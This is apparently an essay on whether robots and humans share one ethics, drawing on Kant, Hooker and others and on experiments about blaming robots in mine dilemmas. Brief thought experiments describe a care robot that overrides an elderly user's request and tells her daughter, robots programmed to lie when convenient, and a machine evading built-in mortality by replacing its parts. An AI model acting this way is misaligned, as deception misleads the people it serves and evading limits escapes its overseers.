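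Moore's argument proves less than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Likewise, benefiting others might be what makes an act right, even if "right" and "benefits others" mean different things. But chemists could split water and weigh the products, and it is hard to think of a similar experiment for rightness.

A more modest scientific ethics avoids both objections, because science can establish what serves an end once somebody has accepted that end. In 1953 the philosopher Asher Moore argued that no ethical principle could both hold for everyone and move people to act. Hartman offered the law of gravitation as a counterexample, since it holds for everyone and deters people from stepping out of windows. But it deters them only because they don't want to be hurt or killed, so a robot that doesn't care whether it survives has no reason of its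 own to avoid the fall.

A scientific ethics that covers only how to achieve a given aim, and not which aim to choose, could apply to both robots and humans. If the aim is to benefit others, medicine and psychology can guide a nurse and a robot equally well. The nurse's aim has to come from her nature and upbringing, and the robot's from its engineers.

### The same standard, the same rules, the same blame

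The claim that one ethics applies to robots and humans can mean that the same standard determines which of their acts are right, that both should follow the same rules in practice, or that both deserve praise and blame under the same conditions. These meanings are easy to confuse, so showing that a robot can't deserve blame may seem to show that its acts can't be right or wrong either.

The ethics of robots and humans differ when saving a stranger means risking oneself. Suppose a visitor is lying unconscious in a smoke-filled hospital store room. She has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if she waits for the fire crew and a 70 per cent chance if somebody drags her out now. A porter who goes in has a 30 per cent chance of dying, and a robot has the same chance of burning.

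A standard can count everyone's welfare equally, including the agent's, and measure it in lives. If the porter goes in, the expected result is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so he should wait. If the robot goes in, the expected result is 0.2 minus whatever patients lose if the hospital has to replace it. Unless that loss is very large, the robot should go in. The hospital should therefore have different rules for porters and robots, even though it judges both by the same standard.

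If benefit to others were all that counted, the porter should probably go in too, unless his death would do too much harm to his family and later patients. Even if he should go in, the hospital would be unwise to make this a rule for porters, because many would disobey it and some would resign. The rules for robots and porters could therefore still differ, since robots don't resign.

Praise and blame also differ. Many people would call the porter a hero if he went in, and few would blame him if he waited. A robot that drives in has done the right thing, but it is odd to call it brave if it has no welfare to lose. If it stays outside, the hospital calls a technician to repair it instead of blaming it. Surveys can show whether people apply the same norms to robots and humans, but they can't settle which norms ought to apply.

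### Kant's law for rational beings

Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for a common standard. His basic principle, the categorical imperative, requires people to act only on maxims that they could will as universal laws. A maxim is a personal rule of the form "I will do this for that purpose". According to *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023), the principle binds all rational beings unconditionally. Kant didn't assume that all rational beings were human. In a passage quoted in White's *Autonomous Reboot*, he based the dignity of humanity and of "every other intelligent nature whatsoever" on autonomy. If a robot were rational in Kant's sense, this principle would apply to it, whatever it was made of.

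The law also looks like something a computer could apply, because it doesn't contain a list of forbidden acts. Olson has turned it into a formal logic. His example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from her friend Jan with a false promise to repay it. The logic replaces the particular people with variables and produces a universal law:

$$\forall a_1\,\big[\mathrm{Wills}(a_1, \mathrm{HasTravelMoney}(a_1)) \rightarrow \exists a_2\,\mathrm{Does}(a_1, \mathrm{falsePromise}(a_2))\big]$$

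In words, everyone who wills to have money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. In such a world, Jan wouldn't believe Karli's promise, so it wouldn't get her the money, and the maxim is therefore impermissible. Olson chose this practical reading of Kant because it also covers violence. A murder for money would be pointless if everyone who wanted the money murdered for it, since the murderer would be the next victim. The logic takes the agent's purpose into account, unlike a bare rule against causing harm, which would forbid a surgeon to operate on a willing patient.

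The verdict depends a lot on how the maxim describes the act. Olson's universal law covers only people who want to travel. Lenders in that world might still trust someone who needed rent money, so Karli could say she needed it for rent. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want, but people could also tailor the purpose.

One of his axioms, that an agent must be alive to will anything, is awkward for an ethics common to robots and humans. If "alive" is meant biologically, a robot running this logic could judge Karli's maxims but could have none of its own. But the false-promise case does not depend on biology, and the axiom might only need to require that the agent still exists and can act.

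Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, had already programmed the version of Kant's principle that forbids treating people merely as means. They interpret this as requiring an agent to make everyone affected by an action part of its goal. Such programs show that a machine can apply parts of Kant's ethics, but not that the machine has a reason to obey the result.

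### Hooker's derivation

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that any being that acts on reasons, human or machine, is already committed to ethics. He starts from what an action is. Biology fully explains why a mosquito bites. When a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, biology explains his behaviour, but so do his reasons. He has often heard that it works, the hiccups are annoying, and he may as well try. For Hooker, behaviour is an action only if it has both kinds of explanation. The reasons can be bad, but they have to be coherent.

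A machine can meet this condition. Hooker imagines a household robot that has not washed the dishes. When its owner asks why, it answers that its joints are beginning to rust and that the mechanic told it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. If it can routinely give answers like this, the owner can reasonably explain its behaviour by its reasons, even if he also knows the program and could predict everything it does.

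Suppose now that the robot, or its owner, tells a lie because it is convenient to deceive somebody. Hooker's argument continues as follows:

1. The liar takes the convenience of deceiving someone as a sufficient reason to lie.
2. Whether a reason justifies an act does not depend on who has the reason.
3. The liar is therefore committed to a policy for everyone: lie whenever deception is convenient.
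4. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies and nobody would be deceived.
5. The liar wants to deceive, so he can't consistently adopt the policy. He both adopts it and rejects it.
6. His reasons are incoherent, so they can't explain what he did, and his lie was not an action.

Step 4 tests whether the liar's reasons are consistent with everyone acting on them, a requirement Hooker calls the generalisation principle. It doesn't predict that other people will start lying. Hooker concludes that all genuine actions are ethical, and therefore that a truly autonomous machine is ethical.

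The test is more flexible than Kant's own view of lying. Suppose the police ask where a refugee is hiding, and somebody lies to protect him. If everyone in this position lied, the police would stop believing such answers, but they still wouldn't learn where the refugee was. The lie would achieve its purpose, so it passes the test.

Step 3 is open to doubt. A chess player can see that her opponent has an excellent reason to take her queen without choosing for him to take it. A selfish liar could similarly admit that others have reason to lie to him while hoping they won't. Hooker needs the stronger claim that acting on a reason means legislating for everyone who has it, and a liar who only wants to get away with something may never accept that.

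The last step is even less convincing. A swindler's reasons may be inconsistent in Hooker's sense, but they explain his behaviour well enough for the police to set a trap for him. If a care robot lies to patients whenever it is convenient, Hooker can say that it isn't truly autonomous, but that doesn't make the patients safer. His conclusion is true by his definition of autonomy, so an engineer still has to find out whether a particular machine meets that definition.

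Hooker also derives a duty to promote other people's welfare. Someone who pursues happiness for its own sake can't consistently hold that only his own happiness is valuable. This argument applies to people because nearly everyone wants to be happy. A robot that doesn't pursue happiness could care nothing for anyone's welfare and still be consistent. The requirement of consistency might therefore bind robots and humans equally, while the duty to promote others' welfare would bind a robot only if its makers had given it the goal of happiness.

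### What people and robots need in order to live together

A less ambitious argument for shared standards is that robots and people will have to deal with each other. In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers lists what an ethics needs if autonomous agents of any kind are to live well together. The agents need simple rules for emergencies, such as a child running into traffic, when there is no time to deliberate. They also need to learn from feedback when a quick response turns out to be wrong, so a robot must be able to explain its decisions and understand people's criticism. It must earn trust slowly and can lose it through one bad decision.

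Every item on the list would suit a new nurse as well as a new robot. But Kuipers thinks that morality differs between societies and changes over time, so his argument supports robots sharing the ethics of the people around them, not a law that binds all rational beings. He also writes that only competent adult humans can take full responsibility for what they do, but that we expect children, animals, companies and robots to behave as well as they can.

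Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, look for common ground between humans and machines in the idea of purpose. Aristotle thought that every living thing has a function and does well by fulfilling it, and the cyberneticists of the 1940s found goal-directed behaviour in machines as well as animals. Aristotle considered reason the distinctive human function. Berberich and Diepold argue that if a machine had the same capacity for reason and character, its virtue would probably lie in using that capacity well, as human virtue does. They therefore reject the view that only humans can act morally.

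The argument applies only to machines that resemble humans in this respect. For other machines, it suggests that humans and robots need different ethics, because Aristotle thought that different kinds of thing have different functions and therefore different excellences. He also thought that a living being's function lies in its own nature, whereas a hospital gives a delivery robot its function and can change it.

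### Torrance's separate ethics for robots

Steve Torrance, a cognitive scientist, doubts that present kinds of robot can be full members of the moral community. In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* (Torrance, 2008), he considers what he calls the organic view, which holds that machines run by computation are unlikely to be sentient (able to feel) and therefore lack full moral status. In *Artificial consciousness and artificial ethics* (Torrance, 2014), he develops a realist position that ties a being's moral status closely to whether it can consciously feel satisfaction or suffer.

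Robots will make decisions that matter morally even if they feel nothing. Torrance (2009), in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, therefore proposes a "paraethics", a set of quasi-moral standards for how robots treat us and themselves, and for how we treat them. The precepts would differ by field, for example between policing and hospitals. If a robot soldier must decide whom to shoot, its makers need to build in standards whether or not it can have genuine duties.

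Paraethics aims to make robot behaviour approximate morally acceptable human behaviour, so its standard comes from human ethics, even though it can seem to give robots a separate one. Having different precepts for each field is compatible with this, since nurses and police officers also have different codes. Torrance doubts whether robots can really have duties and whether we can have duties to them. Someone who shares these doubts can still judge a robot soldier's shot by the standard that applies to a human soldier's.

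He also admits that the restrictive view may be mistaken. If it is, paraethics has a practical disadvantage, because people used to treating a robot's claims as quasi-moral might be slow to notice if a later robot could suffer.

### Whether a machine built to obey can be free

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens objected in 2009 that a machine can't follow Kant's ethics in the way Kant intended. Kantian moral agents must be rational and free, but engineers who want a machine to always behave ethically fix its behaviour in advance. His example is a military robot that could not withhold fire once it had sound orders to shoot. Such a machine may do what Kant's law requires, but it doesn't choose to. If engineers gave it real freedom, it could also choose to do wrong, which they don't want. White quotes and answers these arguments.

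Hooker responds to the point about freedom by arguing that engineers can implant goals in a machine without destroying its autonomy, because it still acts on coherent reasons. Nature and society implant goals in us too. The reply is fair, but it relies on Hooker's weaker idea of freedom. For Kant, a will that simply follows implanted inclinations isn't free, and humans are free because they can obey the moral law against their inclinations.

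Kant's theory also contains a reply to Tonkens's objection. Kant thought that a perfectly good or "holy" will would follow the moral law without any temptation to break it. The same law would describe its conduct, but it would make no sense to tell such a will that it "ought" to obey. A robot that couldn't lie would resemble a holy will in this one respect, though it might not have a will at all. The objection is therefore a reason not to say that the robot obeys a command or deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the robot's honesty conforms to a different law from ours.

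Beavers, in *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?*, accepts that a genuine Kantian robot would have to be capable of immoral behaviour. He concludes that we can't morally want one and should want robots that only simulate morality. That seems right for a robot that handles insulin. People knowingly have children who may behave badly, but they rarely put a child in charge of a hospital's drugs.

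Tonkens also argues that making a Kantian robot would break Kant's moral law, because people would build it for their own purposes and so treat it merely as a means. The robot, applying the same law, would have to regard its own existence as morally abhorrent. Neither conclusion follows. Parents have often had children partly to help on the farm, and this is wrong in Kant's terms only if they treat the children *merely* as help. And someone conceived through a crime can condemn the crime without loathing his own existence.

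White also revives an argument that Laszlo Versenyi made in 1974. For Kant, moral agents have value in themselves, whatever their bodies are like. People who can make more such agents neglect a talent if they don't, so Kantians may even have a duty to build moral robots. The argument proves too much, since it would also seem to require everyone who can raise a child well to have one. Versenyi conceded that no such robot could be perfectly safe, because its makers would have to give it almost infinite knowledge of what is good or bad for people in every situation.

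### Need, pain, death and copying

Robots also differ from humans in ways that matter to ethics whether or not robots are free. A single ethics can accommodate differences in need most easily. A patient needs food and a robot needs electricity, so the rules for looking after them differ, but a common standard can explain why.

Pain is a bigger difference between robots and humans. Hooker doubts that machines, as we normally conceive them, are similar enough to living beings for us to have duties to their welfare. This doesn't require a separate standard either, because a standard based on welfare already gives us no such duties to a robot that has no welfare.

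Death is more difficult for Hooker, because he thinks we owe autonomous machines respect for their autonomy even if they feel nothing. Murder is inconsistent with all of the victim's plans, so he concludes that nobody may throw out an autonomous household robot just because a newer model is available. Even if the robot sometimes wrecks the furniture, he thinks its owner should repair it rather than discard it. Hooker sees that obsolete robots could accumulate as a result, and considers building mortality into them, but a sufficiently clever machine could get round this by replacing its own parts.

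He gives too little weight to the fact that software can be stored. A robot whose owner saves its program and memories can resume its plans in another body ten years later. Switching it off may then be closer to anaesthetising a person than to murder, though the delay could still disrupt plans that depend on timing. The same principle of respect for an agent's plans would forbid killing a person but permit storing a robot, because storage interrupts the robot's plans without ending them.

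Kuipers suggests that exact copies of a robot needn't each earn trust separately, since people can apply what they learn about one to all the others. Hooker's test, "what if everyone did this?", is also no longer hypothetical for a fleet of copies. A person who tells a convenient lie can be fairly sure that the rest of the town won't tell it too. But if an engineer gives 10,000 robots a program that lies when it is convenient, they will all do so, and patients will soon stop believing robots.

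If robots ever had welfare, however, copying them would cause trouble for any standard that adds welfare up. Suppose a robot gets a small pleasure, worth 0.01, from playing music in a ward at night, and 20 patients each lose 1 because they can't sleep. Under such a standard, a single robot should stop the music, but it should continue if 2,001 copies enjoy it, because their pleasure adds up to 20.01. An owner could therefore change the result by making more copies. Counting identical copies as one individual wouldn't solve the problem for long, because they would stop being identical as soon as they had different experiences. Ethics has rarely had to deal with this because humans can't multiply so quickly. A common standard would need a better answer before it could cover such robots.

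### Learning about human ethics from robots

Some researchers hope that ethical robots will help people understand their own ethics. Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü, in *Robots – Ethical by Design*, compare this with research on intelligence. Engineers who built intelligent machines learned how much intelligence depends on having a body and being in a particular environment, and ethical machines might bring similar surprises. In Philosophy Now's *Machine Morality* issue of 2009, the Andersons described how trying to build ethical machines had advanced their understanding of ethics. According to White, the ethicist Wendell Wallach wants a comprehensive model of moral agency that researchers could use to test theories of how humans reach satisfactory decisions.

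Programming exposes gaps in ethical theories. Philosophers disagree about what Kant meant by a contradiction, so Olson had to choose one meaning before he could prove anything. Asimov's laws had gaps too. But these are discoveries about theories, and a theory can be clear and consistent without describing how anyone thinks.

A robot's good behaviour is weak evidence about how humans decide, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as they do in the flight of birds and aeroplanes. A robot could reach the same verdicts as a nurse by looking them up in a table. Its program would count as evidence about the nurse only if it predicted her judgements in new cases, especially where rival programs make different predictions.

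Suppose one program evaluates acts by their consequences and another by Hooker's generalisation test. A nurse has lost a letter that a dying patient asked her to post, and tells the widower that she posted it. He is comforted and will never find out. The first program classifies the lie as acceptable, while the second classifies it as wrong because widowers wouldn't believe such reassurances if every nurse in her position gave them. If most people condemn the lie even after they accept that nobody will discover it, that is evidence that they don't judge as the first program does. This one case wouldn't show that they use the generalisation test, since they might condemn the lie for another reason, such as a belief that the widower has a right to know.

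Shared errors would be even better evidence that a program makes moral judgements the way people do. People sometimes change their verdict when only the wording of a case changes, and they judge differently in a hurry. A program that worked as we do should make the same mistakes. If researchers disabled one of its parts, its judgements should change as people's do after a corresponding brain injury. A hospital would prefer a robot without these faults, so the robots that are best to work with may not be the ones that teach us most about human judgement.

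## How people judge a robot and a human for the same act

Psychologists have studied whether people judge robots and humans by the same standard, usually by giving them a short story and changing only who acts in it. They randomly assign participants to read about either a human or a robot doing exactly the same thing, so if the groups answer differently on average, the agent is the likely reason.

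Participants answer up to three questions. Before they learn what the agent did, they say what it should do, or whether an action is permissible. Afterwards they say whether it did wrong and how much blame it deserves. The answers don't always match, even when the agent is human. Suppose a nurse gives a patient twice the right dose because a pharmacist put the wrong label on the bottle. Everyone agrees that nurses shouldn't give double doses. Some people will say she did something wrong and others will say only the pharmacist did, but hardly anyone will blame her much once they know about the label.

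The gaps between different kinds of moral judgment may be wider for robots than for humans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) point out in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* that someone who says a robot shouldn't give a double dose only has to assume that it can follow a rule. Someone who blames it for a mistake has to assume that it could have prevented the mistake. To blame it for a deliberate choice, people also have to assume that it can weigh conflicting reasons and choose for itself.

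The experiments in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) compared how people judge an action by a single person, a group of people or a robot. Whether participants thought the action was wrong depended almost entirely on whether the agent had foreseen the harm, and hardly at all on what kind of agent it was. But they blamed the robot somewhat less than the humans in nearly every version.

### One miner or four

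Most of the evidence comes from variants of one story. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, is inspecting a rail switch in a coal mine when a train carrying four miners approaches with no brakes. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The repairman or robot can send it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill one miner who can't hear it because of his headset.

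*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of this kind, from two online experiments with a total of 316 people. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train and sacrifice the one miner, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. They blamed the human considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, they blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

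The result about what the robot should do attracted attention because it suggested that people want robots to be more utilitarian than humans. It has not held up well in the United States. When Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed 127 answers from the original study, 73.5 per cent of participants had called the sacrifice permissible for a robot and 65.4 per cent for a human. If people in general made no distinction, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about one study in three. Komatsu and colleagues also cite later American replications, unpublished at the time, in which people applied indistinguishable norms to robots and humans.

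Their own experiments compared the United States with Japan. In the first, 503 Japanese adults read a translation of the mine story. In the second, Japanese students and American online workers read a version in which the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, but a worker will fall through it and die.

| Participants and story | Permissible for a human | Permissible for a robot |
|---|---|---|
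| United States, switch (2015 data) | 65.4% | 73.5% |
| Japan, switch | 54.8% | 64.7% |
| United States, chute | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| Japan, chute | 39.7% | 50.6% |

Japanese participants gave the robot more latitude both times. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this from earlier research, which links Japanese people's reluctance to sacrifice one person to their tendency to keep the same relationships all their lives. A robot has no such relationships to protect, so people may be more willing to let it make the sacrifice. The chute story results matched the prediction, but the comparison covered only two countries, and many other differences between them could explain the result just as well.

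### More blame for doing nothing

The result about blame has proved sturdier. After giving their view on what was permissible, participants learned what the agent had decided and moved a slider between no blame at all and the most blame possible. These are the averages:

| Participants and decision | Human | Robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, switch: sacrifices one | 38.3 | 36.3 | −2.0 |
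| Japan, switch: does nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 | +8.4 |
| Both countries, chute: sacrifices one | 41.2 | 42.4 | +1.2 |
| Both countries, chute: does nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 | +9.4 |

People blamed the robot and the human about equally for sacrificing the miner, but blamed the robot more for letting four others die. Researchers usually report the size of such a difference as

$$d = \frac{\text{robot's average} - \text{human's average}}{s}$$

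where $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from their group's average. In the Japanese switch story, $s$ was about 28 for inaction, so $d$ was 8.4/28, or 0.30. In the chute story, it was 0.36. These are small effects. As a rough guide, with a $d$ of 0.30, a random participant who judged the robot would give more blame than a random participant who judged the human about 58 per cent of the time.

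In the chute experiment, the difference was 0.42 among the Japanese participants but only 0.24 among the Americans, which wasn't statistically significant. But the American sample was 40 per cent smaller, and earlier American data on the same story had given 0.43. Komatsu and colleagues report that across a series of American studies with more than 3,000 participants, the robot again received extra blame only for doing nothing. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz had found further support in three studies of their own. Much of the evidence for this result comes from one group of researchers and their collaborators, though they have tried to disprove it.

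The early paper *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reported that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person. Komatsu and colleagues found the reverse for both robots and humans, most clearly in the chute story, where the robot received 42.4 points of blame for acting and 23.7 for doing nothing. The comparison also depends on details of the story. Scheutz and Malle tried a version in which the agent uses the one person as a means of saving the four, rather than killing him as a side effect. Participants judged the sacrifice worse than inaction, whether a robot or a human made it.

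Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people blame a robot more than a human for inaction, even though they think the same rules apply to both, because they can more easily imagine being the human. They can feel how hard it would be for the repairman to flip the switch and kill a man, so they make allowances for him that they don't make for the robot. If this is right, the difference comes more from mercy towards humans than from special duties for robots. The participants with most to forgive would be those who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that the agent hadn't made it, and the gap in blame was widest among them, at just under 17 points.

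Alternatively, people may assume that a robot has no qualms, and so conclude that it is broken when it does nothing. Their "blame" would then be closer to a complaint about a faulty lift.

### People who refuse to judge the robot

Some participants rejected the question, writing that a robot has no moral compass or conscious thought, or that it only follows its program and the blame belongs to the programmers. In the chute experiment, 25.1 per cent of the Americans and 18.7 per cent of the Japanese who read about the robot gave such answers. Overall, about 18 per cent objected to blaming the robot, while about 5 per cent objected to saying what it was permitted to do. Most people evidently find it natural to apply a rule to a robot, even if they think blaming it makes no sense.

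Age seems unlikely to explain why fewer Japanese than Americans refused to judge the robot. The Japanese in this experiment were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans averaged nearly 37, but the Japanese adults in the switch experiment averaged almost 46 and only 16.3 per cent of them refused. Beliefs about robots' minds don't explain the difference either. Japanese participants were more likely to say that robots can feel fear, pain and joy, but these beliefs didn't predict who refused to judge the robot or what norms people applied to it.

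Komatsu and colleagues excluded everyone who refused to judge the robot before they calculated average blame. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn how people judge a robot when they are willing to do so. But nobody was excluded from the human group for the same reason, so the groups no longer differ by chance alone. In the chute experiment, 151 of the 703 people who read about the robot were excluded. If they had all given it zero blame and were spread evenly over the two decisions, the robot's average for doing nothing would fall from 23.7 to about 18.6, still above the human's 14.3. Its average for the sacrifice would fall from 42.4 to about 33.3, well below the human's 41.2. In this rough check, people still blame the robot more than the human for inaction, but the finding that they blame both about equally for the sacrifice depends on excluding those who refused.

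### Cars, drones and doctors

Results vary in studies that use scenarios other than the mine. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz ran three studies with a dilemma about national security. People applied the same norms to artificial agents and humans but blamed them to different degrees, as in the American mine studies. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), people blamed machine drivers more than human ones across different situations. They also blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in new or complex ones.

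Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, described cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine both act autonomously. Across three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This matters for experiments that describe only one agent, because participants have nobody else to blame unless they think of the programmer themselves.

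*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of the United States, Japan and Germany, says the evidence on whether people blame robots more or less than humans is mixed and depends strongly on context. It cites work, based on real cases of artificial intelligence breaking moral norms, in which people judged the machine less harshly than a human.

People can also object to a machine making the decision, whatever it decides. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies on driving, law, medicine and war. They conclude that people don't want machines to make such decisions, partly because machines lack a complete mind. This is compatible with the mine results, because someone may think that a robot should never control the switch but that, if it does, it should do what a repairman should do.

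In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants found an artificial driver's decisions less permissible overall than a human driver's. The pattern differed when the choice was between the person in the driver's seat and two pedestrians. Participants thought significantly less of a human driver who let the pedestrians die than of one who saved them, but made no such clear distinction for the machine. A plausible reason is that a human driver who lets the pedestrians die saves himself, while the machine saves somebody else. If so, participants judged both drivers by something like advantage to others, which led them to judge the same outcome differently.

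### Intentions and outcomes

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How humans judge machines*, proposed more generally that people judge machines by the outcomes of their actions, and humans more by their intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes this difference, the result of more than 80 randomised experiments, as two different moral philosophies.

Suppose one nurse changes a patient's tablets to help him and he collapses, while another changes them to hurt him and by luck he feels better. Someone who judges by intention will think the second nurse much worse. If the nurses were robots and only outcomes mattered, the first would be worse, even though it was programmed to help. Judging robots this way would make some sense, because most people don't know how to read a robot's intentions and can see only what happened.

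The rule doesn't always hold. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, whether people thought a robot's action was wrong depended largely on what the robot foresaw, even though foresight is a mental state. People usually blame a human more when the outcome is worse, but they blamed the robot less when somebody was hurt than when nobody was. Perhaps people look for a human to blame when someone has been hurt.

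The wording of a story can also change how people judge a robot. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports seven experiments. When the stories described the robot in terms of mental states, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed the mental language and clarified the question about moral responsibility, participants gave both robots and humans more praise, and saw more intention, when the consequences were good. "Responsible" can simply mean "caused", as when a storm is responsible for a fallen tree, and some participants in the earlier experiments may have used it that way. Veruggio expected this kind of confusion, so he put a star on words like "intention" when they apply to robots.

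### Robovie and the lost 20 dollars

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) studied how people judge a robot that denies them money, rather than a robot in a mine that they only read about. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese institute ATR. At the end, the student went on a scavenger hunt with a 20-dollar prize. Robovie scored the hunt wrongly and denied the student the money. The researchers then interviewed each student for 50 minutes.

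According to the University of Washington's *robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012), 65 per cent of the students said that the robot Robovie was at least partly to blame, and some accused it of lying or cheating. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that many became visibly upset. The students held Robovie less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

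Comparing Robovie with a vending machine is useful because people also get angry with vending machines that keep their coins. If the students had only been expressing anger, they should have rated the two alike. But the 65 per cent represents just 26 of 40 students, and with so small a sample, the share among similar students could be anywhere from about half to more than three-quarters. All of them had also just chatted with a friendly robot, which may have encouraged them to treat it as a person.

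*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reported a different result in the laboratory, where people who met a robot in person were unwilling to blame or punish it. Online participants were more willing to punish it. Kahn's students blamed a robot that was in the room with them, so what the robot did, how well it talked and what the participant lost probably matter more than distance.

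*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) draws on 36 studies and finds that human-like behaviour and cultural context can lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. Researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of this perception, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. The mine experiments suggest some caution about such signs, since a person can move a slider to 24 for a robot without having decided that it is an agent of any kind.

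### Whether people's verdicts can settle the matter

These experiments measure how people judge, and a common judgement can be mistaken. Courts in medieval France tried pigs for killing children, but that doesn't show that pigs can commit murder. The students who accused Robovie of cheating were wrong about the facts, because the researchers had arranged for it to misjudge the score. Whether a robot could cheat depends on what a moral agent must be, and more interviews wouldn't settle that.

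The Japanese results don't show that a robot may do what a human may not. If majority opinion could make it so, robots would have this special permission in Japan but not in the United States, where participants drew no such distinction. A repairman who kills a man to save four others may suffer for it for the rest of his life, and a robot presumably won't. That may be a good reason for different rules, but a common standard can also allow for his suffering, as it can for the danger to the porter in the smoke-filled store room. Surveys can help to find such reasons, especially when participants explain their answers.

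Some philosophers would reply that this treats blame too much like a measurement people get right or wrong, when blame is something people do to each other. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of how people blame robots for errors, follows the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that blame expresses attitudes such as resentment, which in turn express a demand on the wrongdoer. Blame also helps keep people to shared moral standards. On a strong version of this view, being responsible just means being someone others can appropriately hold to account, so how people actually use blame would partly determine who is responsible.

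The reply has force, but it leaves "appropriately" unexplained, and the practice of blaming has its own standards. People expect a blamer to have evidence, and *Who is responsible?* cites experiments in which participants revised their blame when they received new information. One could test Kahn's students the same way by telling them how the researchers had set Robovie up and asking them again. If most of them then became angry at the researchers instead, the robot had been the wrong target by the students' own standards. *Robots to Blame?* goes further and argues that blaming robots can't satisfy the rational constraints on blame and is morally wrong in itself.

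Blame of robots may also be less trustworthy than blame of humans. People who accuse a colleague unjustly can lose a friend or a job, so they have an incentive to be careful. According to *Who is responsible?*, biases can appear when people feel less need to justify their blame, as they may with outsiders. A robot doesn't resent a false accusation, and a fictional robot in an online survey can't respond to one.

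Even so, blaming a robot might have some of the same effects as blaming a person. Kuipers wanted robots to understand people's criticism and learn from it. If several patients told off a delivery robot for cutting in front of wheelchairs, it might stop, as a porter often would. The porter might also feel ashamed and apologise, and some patients would want that from the robot too. A programmed apology might satisfy them until they learned that every robot in the building gives the same one.

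## Whether a robot can be a moral agent

A moral agent deserves praise or blame for what it does, whether or not the praise or blame improves its behaviour. Patients who scold a delivery robot may get better service from it, but people also train puppies by scolding them, and nobody thinks a puppy does moral wrong when it chews a shoe. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, distinguishes moral agency from agency in general. A dog is an agent because it can act, unlike a tree, which only grows leaves. A moral agent is also accountable for its behaviour under moral standards.

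Suppose Ruth, who is 84, lives alone with a care robot that runs on a language model. It reminds her about her tablets, chats with her and adapts to her habits. One night she slips in the bathroom. She isn't badly hurt, and she asks the robot not to tell her daughter, who keeps mentioning nursing homes. The robot rings the daughter the next morning and then tells Ruth. A human carer who did this might deserve thanks, or Ruth's anger, but philosophers disagree about whether the robot could deserve either.

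### Consciousness and feeling

Himma thinks that a moral agent has to choose freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong takes moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, the ability to see which facts make a principle relevant, and the ability to apply it to clear cases. None of this mentions consciousness, and Ruth's robot may manage a fair amount of it. Himma brings consciousness in through accountability:

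1. A moral agent is accountable, so others can rationally praise, reward, censure or punish it.
2. These responses are rational only towards a being that can experience states such as pride and shame.
3. A robot without consciousness can't experience them.
4. Such a robot is therefore not a moral agent.

The second premise is doubtful. People praise a nurse who died while getting patients out of a fire, though she will never feel proud of it. Himma could answer that she was able to feel pride when she acted. But then the praise is rational for some reason other than its effect on her, and the argument needs another link between being able to feel and deserving praise.

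Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, offers one. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows the zombie from the philosophy of mind, where it is an exact physical duplicate of a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel neither joy nor guilt. She thinks that algorithms are zombies of a limited kind, because they match people only in certain tasks. Her argument concerns understanding:

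1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A fact is a moral reason for an agent only if the agent cares about it and understands why it matters.
3. A being that feels nothing can't care about anything, and can't understand what it means to inflict pain.
4. Robots feel nothing, so they aren't moral agents.

In Véliz's example, a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says the woman's aching arms aren't a reason for the robot, because it has only an instruction to help. This describes Nao well, since the harm of a missed dose was a number that a doctor had typed in. Véliz therefore argues that a robot couldn't be one of Moor's explicit ethical agents without also being a full one. She adds that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This was easier to say in 2021 than it is now, when Ruth could argue with her robot and it might change its plan.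 Véliz could call Ruth's arguments just another input, but she would then be relying on the claim that robots don't feel, and their inability to be persuaded would no longer be separate evidence.

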